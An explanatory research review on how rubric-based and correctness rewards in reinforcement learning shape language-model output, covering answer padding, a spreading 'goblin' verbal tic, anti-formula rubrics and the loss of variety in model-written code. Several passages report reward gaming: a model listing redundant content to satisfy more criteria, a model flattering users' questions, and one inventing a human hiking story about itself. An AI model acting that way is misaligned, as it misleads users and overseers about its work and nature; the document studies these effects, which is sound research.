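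*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) examines which parts of a rubric a model sacrifices. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub rubrics with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and sorted the criteria for chat into five groups, including instruction following, factual reliability and communication style. The total reward rose throughout the run, but the score for communication style stagnated and the score on criteria about conciseness fell. In the answers behind this decline, the model listed irrelevant or redundant content to satisfy more criteria. Average answer length rose by 38% between steps 400 and 600.

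This trade raises the reward because the reward is a weighted sum. Suppose instruction following has 50% of a rubric's weight and conciseness has 5%. If extra paragraphs raise the first score by 10 percentage points and lower the second by 50, the reward gains 0.05 and loses 0.025, for a net gain of 0.025, even though the answers are far less concise. Xia and colleagues reduced the effect by changing how the groups of criteria are combined.

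A medical model from Wang, Liu and colleagues shows the same tradeoff with rubrics that do penalize mistakes. Training on 2,000 conversations raised its completeness score on HealthBench-Hard from 0.8 to 38.1 but lowered its communication quality score from 57.5 to 45.3.

But Xia and colleagues didn't see the same severe collapse in science answers. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics from RubricHub for 600 steps and tested it on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

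| Qwen3-4B on ResearchQA | Highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini as training judge | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Xia and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini as training judge | 80.0 | 79.6 |

The two teams graded the benchmark differently, so scores can be compared only within each row. The first model lost about a third of its score and the second lost almost nothing. The newer training judge may explain the difference, but the teams also used different numbers of questions and of answers per question. Training on a fixed rubric for 600 steps therefore doesn't always produce a collapse.

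Rubrics do not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment on prompts with detailed instructions, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. After training, the average answer was 33% shorter (733 tokens instead of 1,097), and the number that satisfied every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Models may gain less from padding when rubrics are short and carefully chosen. The growth in length elsewhere seems to depend more on the content and number of the criteria than on the use of a rubric itself.

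### OpenAI's goblins

A reward for style can also spread a single mannerism, even an unconventional one. OpenAI describes an example in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors and became more common with GPT-5.4.

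ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI then compared how the rewards used in training scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. If these words had not affected the reward, the expected figure would be around 50%.

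OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. They were still much rarer without the instructions because they started from a lower rate. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, as they do for docstrings on trial division and on sieves.

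OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers became examples for later training by imitation. A mannerism can therefore continue after the reward that produced it is removed. OpenAI found many of the words in the data used to train GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy option. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction there to suppress the words.

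This is good evidence that a reward for style can spread a habit nobody asked for. The researchers compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the words through training. They don't report retraining a model without the reward, which would settle whether the reward caused the habit. OpenAI doesn't describe how the reward worked, so it may not have been a rubric. The habit was also confined to a few words, so it doesn't show that the model's answers became more alike in structure or reasoning.

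OpenAI noticed the goblins because the word is odd and easy to search for, but still took months to trace their source. This is worrying because a subtler habit, such as a growing preference for three-item lists or for guard clauses at the top of every function, would look like ordinary good style.

### Rubrics against formulaic writing

If rubrics can produce formulaic prose, a developer might add a criterion against it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, did this when they trained a model called Rubicon from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built more than 10,000 rubrics and used about 5,000 training examples. One rubric describes a style called plain narrative, which has short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion. Under this rubric, the judge should treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure and penalize clichés and generic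 statements about life.

Rubicon, the trained model, averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, mostly for writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, up from 65.3 for the original model. The paper also reports that Rubicon's prose sounded less like a machine's, and supports this with sample answers. When asked when it had felt most alive, the original model said it had no such experiences and suggested some the user might have had, while Rubicon told a first-person story about hiking alone in the Alps.

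The story avoids the usual chatbot format, but it is hardly plain narrative, since the narrator's body is "a symphony of ache" and the mountain answers back. The model also invents a human life for itself. The sample shows that a rubric can move a model away from one familiar style, but not that the new style is free of clichés.

Rubicon's early training also produced formulaic answers. The model learned to open by praising the user's question and to comment on the quality of its own response. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues wrote a separate rubric to detect these two patterns and gave zero reward to any answer that contained either. They report that this made longer training possible.

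Bans like these need careful wording, because a broad one can teach a new habit. A rule against any comment the model makes on its own answer would also penalize "I might be wrong about this". A rule that rewards one clear recommendation would penalize an answer that gives several reasonable options. A model trained on both rules might well learn to sound more certain than it should.

Training on one kind of rubric also made the model worse at other skills. Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered its scores on two tests of instruction following by about 6 points each. Training only on instruction following lowered a score for emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The researchers therefore trained the model in stages, starting with instruction following. The final model kept most of its general abilities, although its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from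 63.8 to 59.4.

So rubrics don't have to favour the bullet points and headings that Yang and colleagues' model came to use. But a rubric could replace one style with another without preserving variety. If Rubicon answered every personal question with a reflective story about a mountain, each answer might still score well against the rubric's ban on formulas, because the judge reads them one at a time. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues don't report comparing answers to different questions.

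## Is model-written code uniform, and would it be so without these rewards?

On programming-contest problems, current models use a much narrower range of solutions than human programmers. Most of this uniformity would probably exist without quality rewards. Models trained only to give correct answers also lose variety, and in two model families whose training stages are public, answers were already similar before reinforcement learning began.

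### What counts as a different program?

The simplest measures compare text, for example by counting the short runs of words that two programs share. With these measures, a program counts as new if only its variable names have changed. Comparing syntax trees avoids this if the names are removed first, but a tree still changes when the same work moves into a helper function. Plagiarism detectors, which teachers use on student homework, also ignore names. They search for long stretches of matching code, even if someone has rearranged them.

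A researcher can also run two programs and compare the steps they take, or only the values they return, instead of comparing the form of their code. A judge can decide whether they use the same algorithm. The table shows how each measure should treat the three variants of the trial-division program when compared with the original.

| Measure | New names and a docstring | Helper function | Sieve |
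|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Different | Different | Different |
| Plagiarism detector | Same | Partly the same | Different |
| Syntax tree, without names, comments or docstrings | Same | Different | Different |
| Steps taken when run | Same | Same | Different |
| Judged algorithm | Same | Same | Different |
| Returned values | Same | Same | Same |

A model that wrote all four programs equally often would look highly varied by the first measure and completely uniform by the last.

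The choice of measure can even reverse a result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a reasoning model built from it. On story prompts, the reasoning model's word sequences were more varied than the base model's (0.80 versus 0.23), but its stories were less varied in meaning (0.20 versus 0.54).

Measures of algorithmic variety come closest to what people usually mean by different solutions, but they are not very reliable. *DivAlgo* had six commercial models judge pairs of C++ programs. The judges mostly agreed about which pairs were more different, but not about where a variation becomes a new algorithm. Measures that take less compute matched the judges' majority verdicts only loosely. The test was to rank a pair that the judges called different above one that they didn't, which guessing would get right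 50% of the time. A comparison of dependence graphs (maps of how each statement affects others) was right 58% of the time, and an embedding model trained on judges' verdicts was right 73% of the time.

People find this hard too. *DivAlgo* cites an annotation study by Lee and colleagues in which annotators' agreement fell from 0.58 to 0.25 when the two programs were at least 500 edits apart, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two C++ solutions to the same contest problem are typically more than 1,800 edits apart.

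Where it is possible, tracing a program's steps works better than using the trained embedding model. On a small set of hand-made pairs, a tracing tool called BehaveSim gave an average similarity of 1.00 for pairs that used the same algorithm but were written differently, and 0.46 for pairs that used different algorithms, such as quicksort and bubble sort. The embedding model gave 0.87 and 0.65. But tracing needs intermediate states that can be lined up, and many contest problems don't have them.

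### Models and human programmers

*DivAlgo* compared 24 models with human programmers on 1,000 contest problems. Each model wrote 50 programs per problem, and only programs that passed the tests counted. The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different solutions in a set. It is 1 if all the programs are identical and equals the number of programs if no two have anything in common. A model that used trial division 70% of the time and a completely dissimilar sieve 30% of the time would score 1.84. Programs that differ only partly also raise the score, so it is not a literal count of algorithms.

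The human solutions scored 14.27 on average. The most varied model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.84, even though it had more correct programs per problem (43, compared with 27 for humans). With equal numbers of programs, the model scored 4.18 and the human solutions scored 13.29, so the model reached 31% of the human figure.

That percentage depends on the measure. The table gives four results for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model that also reached 31% on the main measure.

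| Measure | Gemma-4-31B | Humans | Model as a share of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, equal numbers of programs | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Average distance between dependence graphs | 0.049 | 0.215 | 23% |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.173 | 0.374 | 46% |
| How often ten programs include both of two known human approaches | 28.2% | 70.0% | 40% |

The last row covers only problems where the two known approaches belong to different families, such as greedy search and dynamic programming. All four figures are below half, so the gap doesn't depend on one flawed measure.

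The size of the gap is less certain, because the comparison favours the humans in several ways. The benchmark includes only problems that people had solved with at least two different algorithms. The human pool contains about 26 programs per problem, out of an average of 176 correct submissions. If those programs came from the benchmark's selection steps, which were designed to pick programs that were far apart, ordinary submissions would be less varied than 14.27 suggests. The human programs also came from many people, each with their own habits, while each set of model programs came from one model.

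Pooling the models makes the comparison fairer. A mixture of programs from all 24 models scored 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the same number of programs from the most varied single model. Even though the models came from several companies, the pooled score was less than half the human score. When a problem had two known approaches, the models also tended to use the one more popular with human programmers (correlation 0.70). Both results suggest a shared cause, and public code is an obvious candidate.

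Model-written code was already uniform before the current interest in rubrics. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Phi-4 came out in 2024, the year before the name "rubrics as rewards" appeared. On the problems they could solve, they reached 31% and 37% of the human score. The rubric rewards of 2025 and 2026 can't explain these figures, though the models' developers may have favored tidy code in some other way.

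Gemma-4-31B can write more varied solutions when prompted to. *DivAlgo* also showed the model its own earlier programs and asked for a fundamentally different approach each time. The Vendi score rose from 4.14 to 8.83, while the share of programs that passed the tests fell only from 76.8% to 74.2%. On problems with at least 25 correct programs each from the model and from humans, the model reached 70.5% of the human score. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, had a much smaller effect. Much of the gap therefore comes from which solution the model writes by default. That default could come from its original training data or from any later stage of training.

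### Did the starting model already have favourites?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the point in training at which a model's answers become alike. They used Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two model families whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

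The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. After fine-tuning alone, the answers to most questions had an average similarity to each other above 0.7, where 1 means the same in meaning. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the similarity only slightly.

Fine-tuning could have created this similarity or exposed one that was already there. To test this, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of them showed metaphors in the form "X is a Y", but none of those thirty mentioned the test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still favoured one image for each of four topics.

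Next, they added one example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model began using the comparison only after it had appeared five to seven times.

Base models could converge without any fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 completed a sentence about time, its metaphors varied. But when the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot might, 87% of its completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of OLMo 3's completions and 76% of Qwen3's compared time to a thief.

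This is good evidence that fine-tuning can amplify preferences a model already has. It is weaker evidence about code because the controlled experiments used only metaphors. Fortier and colleagues did see similar patterns on other tasks, however, including naming a sorting algorithm. The equivalent for code would be a base model that had been trained on many more trial-division programs than sieves, and wrote trial division almost every time once it began to answer like an assistant. *DivAlgo*'s finding that models lean towards the more popular human approach fits this account.

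But the base model's preferences may not come only from human writing, because recent base models were also trained on text and code written by earlier chatbots. A habit that one model learned from a quality reward could pass to the next through its training data, as OpenAI's creature words did.

Later training can also change which answer a model gives most often. For some topics, the most common image differed between Llama's base model and its finished version. A quality reward could similarly determine which code style becomes the default in a model that would have settled on one anyway.

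### At which stage does variety disappear?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through their training. All three began with the same base model:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned copy, learned from a broader set of examples, and then went through the same two later stages.
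- RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
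| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct lost about two thirds of their variety, and reinforcement learning contributed very little of that loss. Imitating the answers of only two teachers seems to have had the largest effect. The paper didn't test this by changing only the number of teachers, but Instruct regained some variety when it learned from more sources, which fits this explanation.

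For code, much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which eight fail in eight different ways and eight work, using two methods between them. After training, all 16 work and use the same two methods. The programs have become more alike, but the model has lost no correct approach. To separate the loss of mistakes from the loss of correct approaches, the paper measured variety again among correct answers only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the decline on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. On a test of following formatting instructions, it accounted for 83%.

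Those percentages probably understate the narrowing in code, because they come from an embedding model designed for English sentences. The paper also compared syntax trees, and it describes Think's correct programs as structurally homogeneous and the base model's as diverse. But the two figures it gives come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how large the change was.

The RL-Zero models are a more direct test of rewards. The one trained on code, with a reward for passing tests, kept 90% of the base model's variety on code tasks, while one trained with a more general mix of rewards kept all of it. Some of the variety lost with the test-based reward may again have been mistakes.

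### Can a reward for correctness remove a style?

A loss of one tenth is small compared with the losses in two experiments on narrower tasks. Li and colleagues built a model that could write SQL database queries in five solution styles. They then trained it with GRPO, sampled 32 answers to each question, and identified each answer's style from its opening words.

Before training, the model used all five styles. After training with the usual reverse KL penalty, most of its answers were in a single style. With forward KL, which heavily penalizes dropping anything the starting model did, it kept considerably more of the styles. The paper shows this in a chart and doesn't give percentages.

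This experiment didn't reward any particular style, so it shows that GRPO can remove styles without a quality reward, but not why one style became dominant. If that style produced correct queries slightly more often, it earned more reward on average. By the $\exp(d/\beta)$ formula, a style that began at 20% and passed 5 percentage points more often than the other four would reach about 97% at $\beta = 0.01$, the strength Li and colleagues chose for their main reverse-KL runs.

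Their forward-KL method differs from the usual one in more than the penalty's direction. It rehearses the starting model's own correct answers to problems that model could already solve reliably, and it applies no penalty on harder problems. This rehearsal may have done as much to preserve the styles as the choice of divergence did. The researchers also built the five styles into the model deliberately, and a style that a model acquired naturally might be harder or easier to remove.

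d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the effect of correctness rewards more precisely. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common name for training on test-based rewards. They built problems with several correct solutions and a checker that reports which solution a model has given. Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

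In the Python task, for example, the model writes a one-line function that must return one divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself. The numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93 have 4, 2, 2 and 2 such divisors, so there are 32 correct combinations. The measure counts two programs as the same solution if they return the same combination, even if their style or algorithm differs.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and repeated each run five times. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

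The smallest model in the study, with half a billion parameters, lost even its surface variety. At the start of training, eight answers to the same Python problem included 7.99 different texts on average. By the end of training with Dr. GRPO and a reward for correctness alone, all eight were identical, character for character, on every problem in all five runs.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the same feedback as *Rate or Fate?*, in which a model's commonest answers get the most reinforcement. They also tried KL penalties of six strengths. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but generally left the model solving fewer problems, although the tradeoff depended on the task.

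These results seem to conflict with RL-Zero, which kept 93% of its variety after the same general kind of training, but differences between the experiments could explain this. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained small models on 384 problems of one kind, eight times over, and tested them on more problems of that kind. RL-Zero was a larger model, trained on about 105,000 prompts and tested on 15 kinds of task, many of them unlike its training. A correctness reward may greatly reduce a model's variety on the kinds of problem it is trained on and barely reduce it on others. Commercial coding models are trained on a great deal of code, but of many different kinds, so neither experiment reliably shows how much variety they lose.

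### Fewer styles but more working programs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that studies of lost variety count the wrong thing, because random text is extremely varied but useless. They count only outputs that meet a quality bar, and call the result effective semantic diversity.

For code, the researchers wrote 108 open-ended tasks. Each task describes the input, such as lists of four numbers, and gives a function name, but lets the model decide what the function computes. A program counts as working if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs are distinct if they return different values for at least one input. The score is the number of distinct working programs divided by the total number of programs the model wrote.

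Shypula and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with different kinds of later training. On measures that ignore quality, models trained on preferences often produced less varied programs, especially if they were trained by reinforcement learning. Programs from preference-trained models were also more alike in wording and syntax. But these models produced a larger number of distinct working programs than base models or models that had only been fine-tuned.

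Preference training can make a model's working programs more alike and still yield more distinct ones, if it raises the share of programs that work by enough. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 30 work, and 24 of those are distinct. After preference training, 80 out of 100 work, and 40 of those are distinct. The distinct share of working programs has fallen from four fifths to half, but a user now has 40 different working programs to choose from instead of 24. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their code experiments, where preference training greatly increased the share of programs that worked.

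Programs with similar syntax can still compute different things. A model could give every function a docstring, type annotations and a single loop, and still compute an average in one program, a maximum in another and a distance in a third.

This is a sound objection to any study that counts broken programs as variety, and it fits the finding that much of the variety Olmo 3 lost in code consisted of mistakes. It doesn't overturn *DivAlgo*'s result, because *DivAlgo* counted only programs that passed the tests and still found a large gap. The two studies also count different things. In an ordinary programming task, all correct programs must return the same values, so Shypula and colleagues' measure would count them as one program, even if one used trial division and another used the sieve. Their result shows that preference training can increase the variety in what a model's programs compute.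 The evidence on whether it also increases the variety in how they compute a given thing is less encouraging.

### What share belongs to quality rewards?

Quality rewards can cause almost all of the uniformity in a surface feature named in the reward, as they did with type annotations in Yao and colleagues' experiment. The evidence doesn't support a single percentage for how much of the uniformity in model-written code these rewards cause overall.

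No experiment has yet attributed any of the uniformity in algorithms to quality rewards. Other causes can clearly produce a lot of it. Olmo 3 lost about two thirds of its variety in a training process with no separate reward for code quality, and the models that d'Aliberti and colleagues trained became less varied under a reward for correctness alone. Quality rewards may add to the effect, but they are probably not its main cause.

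Olmo 3's DPO stage is a possible exception, because a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs used for Instruct, and its judgements could have favoured certain styles. Instruct lost 23 points of variety at that stage, while Think lost only 4. But Instruct also started the stage with more variety, so the difference can't be attributed to the judge.

That comparison also shows why a percentage would be misleading even with better data. Suppose a model starts with ten approaches to a problem. Fine-tuning alone would leave four, a quality reward alone would leave five, and both together would leave three. If the quality reward comes second, it removes one of the seven lost approaches, but if it comes first, it removes five. Its share of the loss depends on the order of training, although the final model is equally uniform either way.

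Released models can't show whether these rewards make code uniform, because outsiders see only the end result of training. In *DivAlgo*, Gemma-4-31B scored 4.14 and Gemma-4-26B scored 3.50, but the gap could come from their size, training examples, rewards or a combination. d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 graph-colouring problems, with eight attempts at each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. A correctness reward could have caused this, and so could fine-tuning on an earlier model's answers.

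Most developers, including Cosine and Cursor, don't publish enough about their rewards for readers to tell these explanations apart. Comparing copies of a model from just before and just after the stage that introduced the quality reward would narrow the possibilities. If that stage also rewarded passing tests, the comparison would still need a control model trained with only the test reward.

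## When is conventional code what users want, and when is it a loss?

For most everyday patches, a project's maintainers want conventional code because they have to review and maintain it. Conventional code is a loss in narrower cases, when a model uses the wrong convention for a project or when its programs are so similar that they fail on the same inputs and problems.

### Do reviewers prefer familiar code?

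Programmers wrote repetitive code long before language models did. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, trained simple statistical models on ten Java projects and on English text, then measured how well the models predicted passages they had not seen. The measure was cross-entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

which is the average surprise, in bits, at each of the $n$ tokens $a_i$ in a text. With enough context, English came to just under 8 bits per token, about as uncertain as a choice among 250 equally likely words. Some of the Java code came to less than 2 bits, a choice among fewer than four.

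Code can be predictable and still bad, as eighty lines of copied branches would be, but reviewers do seem to favour contributions that look like the rest of the project. *Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) used the same kind of model to score contributions to open-source projects by their similarity to the existing code. Rejected contributions were significantly less similar than accepted ones. Less similar contributions were also more likely to get a thorough review, so unfamiliar code probably takes more of reviewers' time even when they accept it.

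Inexperience could explain some of this. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that experienced contributors conformed more, and they presumably also know better what a project needs. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio, 2021) partly avoids this problem by comparing patches before and after review. It examined 27,736 reviewed patches from OpenStack, a group of open-source cloud computing projects, with the comments removed. The patches were more like previously accepted ones after review than when first submitted. Accepted patches also conformed more than abandoned ones.

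In the paper's example, a method began with two branches, and the revised version kept only the one that resembled other accepted patches. This made the code more typical, but also shorter and simpler, so reviewers may not have asked for conformity as such. The paper gives no numerical estimate of how much patches changed overall.

Reviewers' stated reasons for rejecting code give less support to the idea that style matters. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a project), 545 from five coding agents and 109 from people. They did not need a category for code style. Suboptimal design accounted for 0.9% of the agents' rejections and 5.5% of the human ones. Needless complexity accounted for the rejection of only one pull request, which came from an agent.

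However, 69% of the agents' rejected pull requests came with no explanation, and their own authors had withdrawn some of them. The study also leaves out accepted contributions, where a reviewer may have spent time correcting the style before merging. So it shows that reviewers rarely give style as the main reason for a rejection, but not that style is unimportant.

### What maintainers say they would merge

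A more direct approach is to ask maintainers to write down their standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built this way. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria they would use to decide whether to merge a patch. The benchmark uses several methods to check patches against those criteria.

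| Aspect of the patch | Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run tests written for the task | All the tests pass |
| Behaviour, where designs may differ | A language model adapts the reference tests to the patch's names and wording | The adapted tests pass |
| Existing features, build and formatting | Run the project's own commands | The commands succeed |
| The agent's own tests | Run them on the code as it was before the patch | The tests fail |
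| Scope | Check which files changed, by how much and sometimes where | The changes stay within limits |
| Code quality | A judge compares the patch with a written criterion | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

The fourth check is there because a test that passes on the unfixed code can't have detected the fault.

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker, meaning they wouldn't merge a patch that failed it, or a non-blocker, such as a minor point of readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, however elegant it is. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, if the blockers carry 70% of a task's weight, a clumsy patch that meets all of them and no other criterion scores 0.7.

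One C++ task shows why a maintainer might insist on a particular way of writing something. The project wants all its warnings to go through a new helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds a prefix and prints to the standard error stream. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer requires this form:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

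```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if somebody later changes the helper to write to a log file, the second version will send half of each warning to the file and half to the screen. The criterion is a blocker, so the second version scores zero even though it behaves correctly today.

This is about the best argument for enforcing a convention. The convention protects a future change that tests of present behaviour can't cover, and the person asking for the convention would have to make that change. Enforcing a convention also doesn't require every solution to look alike. FrontierCode's task writers had to try a valid solution different from their own, and if it failed, they treated the criteria as too rigid.

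In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria, and puts more emphasis on requirements the prompt doesn't state, such as reusing existing abstractions and following the project's conventions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

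These scores combine style with correctness, scope and thoroughness. For example, an agent loses marks if it fixes a bug in one place but misses the same bug in a neighbouring function. A low score therefore isn't necessarily due to style, and rewarding conventional code might raise the score only slightly.

### Whose convention?

Writing to `std::cerr` is ordinary C++, and a generic style checker would not flag it. It was wrong only because the project had just adopted a different convention.

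Such local differences are common. To test whether Java code was predictable merely because of Java's rigid syntax, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was more predictable to a model trained on its own code than to models trained on the others. Code therefore looks familiar partly because of patterns specific to its project. Shared formatting tools may have reduced these differences since 2012, but they don't affect which helper function a project uses for its warnings.

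A reward with a fixed list of good habits can't take this into account. Suppose a model has learned to put a docstring on every function it touches, and it is asked for a two-line fix in a project that uses none. The maintainers didn't ask for docstrings, which make the patch longer to review and could push it over a size limit. Cosine's penalty for departing from the surrounding code suits this case better because its target changes with each repository.

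But the surrounding code can be wrong. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because closer review found subtle edge cases that the merged version got wrong. In one task, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the project's implementation. A model that learned to imitate the surrounding code perfectly would reproduce such faults as well as its naming scheme.

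### Similar programs can share faults

Suppose the tests for the prime-number task had left out 9, and a model's trial-division programs all used the condition `d * d < n` instead of `d * d <= n`. The programs would pass the remaining tests but wrongly report that 4, 9, 25 and all other squares of primes are prime. A majority vote among three of these programs would not help, even if they used different variable names and helper functions. A correct sieve would give a different answer for 9, which would reveal the mistake.

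Engineers have long used this idea in N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and compares their answers. If each of three programs is wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on at most 2.8%:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If all three make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the extra two programs were a waste of effort.

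Real programs fall somewhere in between. *DivAlgo* cites a 2026 study by Almeida and colleagues that applied older theories of correlated failure to model-written code. Mixing models, sampling temperatures and programming languages made the combined system measurably more reliable, but didn't guarantee that the programs would fail independently. This supports the practical value of variety. The study varied how the code was generated, not how the model was trained, so it doesn't show that a quality reward increases shared errors.

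A quality reward can also remove a shared fault. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the database programs written by the model rewarded only for passing tests had the same SQL injection flaw, and adding an analyser's score to the reward eliminated it. The safer programs may well have been just as uniform, since they all avoided the same mistake. Whether uniformity makes code more fragile depends on what the programs share, and it is better for them to share a rule that people have examined than a habit the model picked up by accident in training.

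### What happens with many attempts?

Trying again also helps less when a model's answers are similar. Suppose half the problems in a set require checking whether one enormous number is prime, for which a sieve would run out of memory, and half require listing every prime up to some large limit, for which trial division would be too slow. Each method always works on one half and never on the other. A model picks a method at random, regardless of the kind of problem, and tests show whether any of its attempts succeeded.

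| Share of programs that use the sieve | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 99% |
| 13% | 50% | 88% |
| 2% | 50% | 59% |

If a share $s$ of the model's attempts use the sieve, it solves a problem that needs the sieve within ten attempts with probability $1-(1-s)^{10}$. As $s$ falls, the model gets worse at these problems and better at the rest, so its average success with one attempt doesn't change, and a developer who measured only that would see no damage.

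The example exaggerates the problem, because a capable model would usually identify which method a task needs. Where the favoured method always works, less variety does not reduce accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the graph-colouring problems were nearly all duplicates, and every one was correct. Composer 2's best score across several attempts also rose during training with style rewards, but Cursor reported no control run without them.

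Whether a narrow default hurts users also depends on what they know. *DivAlgo* describes experiments by Narula and colleagues on 11 programming tasks, in which irrelevant details in the prompt, such as a team name or a colour theme, substantially changed which algorithms a model used. Naming the algorithm was the most reliable way to control the choice. A user who knows about the sieve can therefore ask for it, but one who has never heard of it will get whatever the model usually writes and may not realise there was an alternative. *DivAlgo* warns that heavy exposure to model-written code could narrow the range of algorithms programmers know, although its experiments tested models, not programmers.

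### From style to invention

A reward for readable code need not affect which algorithm a model chooses. Take a function that checks whether a whole number is a power of two. The plain version keeps halving the number for as long as it is even:

```python
def is_power_of_two(n):
    if n < 1:
        return False
    while n % 2 == 0:
        n //= 2
    return n == 1
```

The other version uses a bit-manipulation trick:

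```python
def is_power_of_two(n):
    # A power of two has a single 1 in binary.
    # n & (n - 1) removes the lowest 1, leaving 0.
    return n > 0 and (n & (n - 1)) == 0
```

In binary, 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111. They have no 1 in the same position, so combining them with `&` gives zero. The same operation on 12 and 11 (1100 and 1011) gives 1000, so 12 is not a power of two.

Both versions can meet the criterion "explain any step a reader might not follow", the second because of its comments, so the model can use either method. If the criterion is "use plain arithmetic and avoid bit manipulation", the second version fails however well its author explains it. With a vaguer criterion, such as "the code is readable", the judge has to decide which of these rules to apply.

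Suppose the model used the trick in 20% of its programs before training, and the stricter criterion is worth 0.05 in reward. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, the formula for the docstring bonus gives the trick a share of 2% after training. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten programs falls from 89% to 18%.

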